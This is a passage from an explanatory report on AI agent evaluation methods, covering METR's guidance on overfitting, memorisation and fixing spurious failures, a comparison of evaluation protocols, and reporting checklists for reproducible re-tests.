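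METR's 2024 guidelines advise evaluators to treat a much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the test tasks as a warning sign of overfitting, especially if the model also fails in different ways on the two sets. If evaluators suspect overfitting, METR suggests they try a less finely tuned agent to see whether it does better on the test tasks. Before evaluators exclude a task for memorisation, METR asks for more specific evidence than a high score alone, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution or a high score despite poor reasoning.

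METR's rules let evaluators fix spurious failures during the final test, either by repairing the fault and running the task again or by counting the run as a success. In a re-test, the comparison is unfair if the second evaluator makes these fixes only for the new scaffold. The baseline rerun has to leave the old scaffold unchanged, so the evaluator would need a third run in which the old scaffold gets the same repairs. If the old scaffold scored 40% on the new tasks in that run, then 4 of the 7 points in our example would come from fixing bugs and 3 from the new design.

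| Protocol | Overfitting | Leaked test items | Changes behind the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI (summary) | Differences between tuning and test tasks | Avoid data leakage | Not mentioned |
| International Network | Separate tuning and evaluation sets | Private items, limited web access, transcript checks | Record version and provider, compare with published scores |
| METR | Separate test tasks, warning signs | Filter training data, look for evidence of memorisation | Not mentioned |

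METR also recommends running the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, to check that the score is reasonable. An open-weight reference model would provide the control described earlier, since its weights can't change between tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the International Network's guidance builds on a NIST draft that was open for public comment until 31 March 2026.

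A baseline rerun is possible only if the first evaluator reported the settings. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, and want journals to enforce it. Of the papers on reasoning models that they could read in full, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. If the original paper left this out, a re-tester could run the baseline both ways and see which result is closer to the old score. But if the model has also changed since the first test, the closer match might come from the wrong setting.
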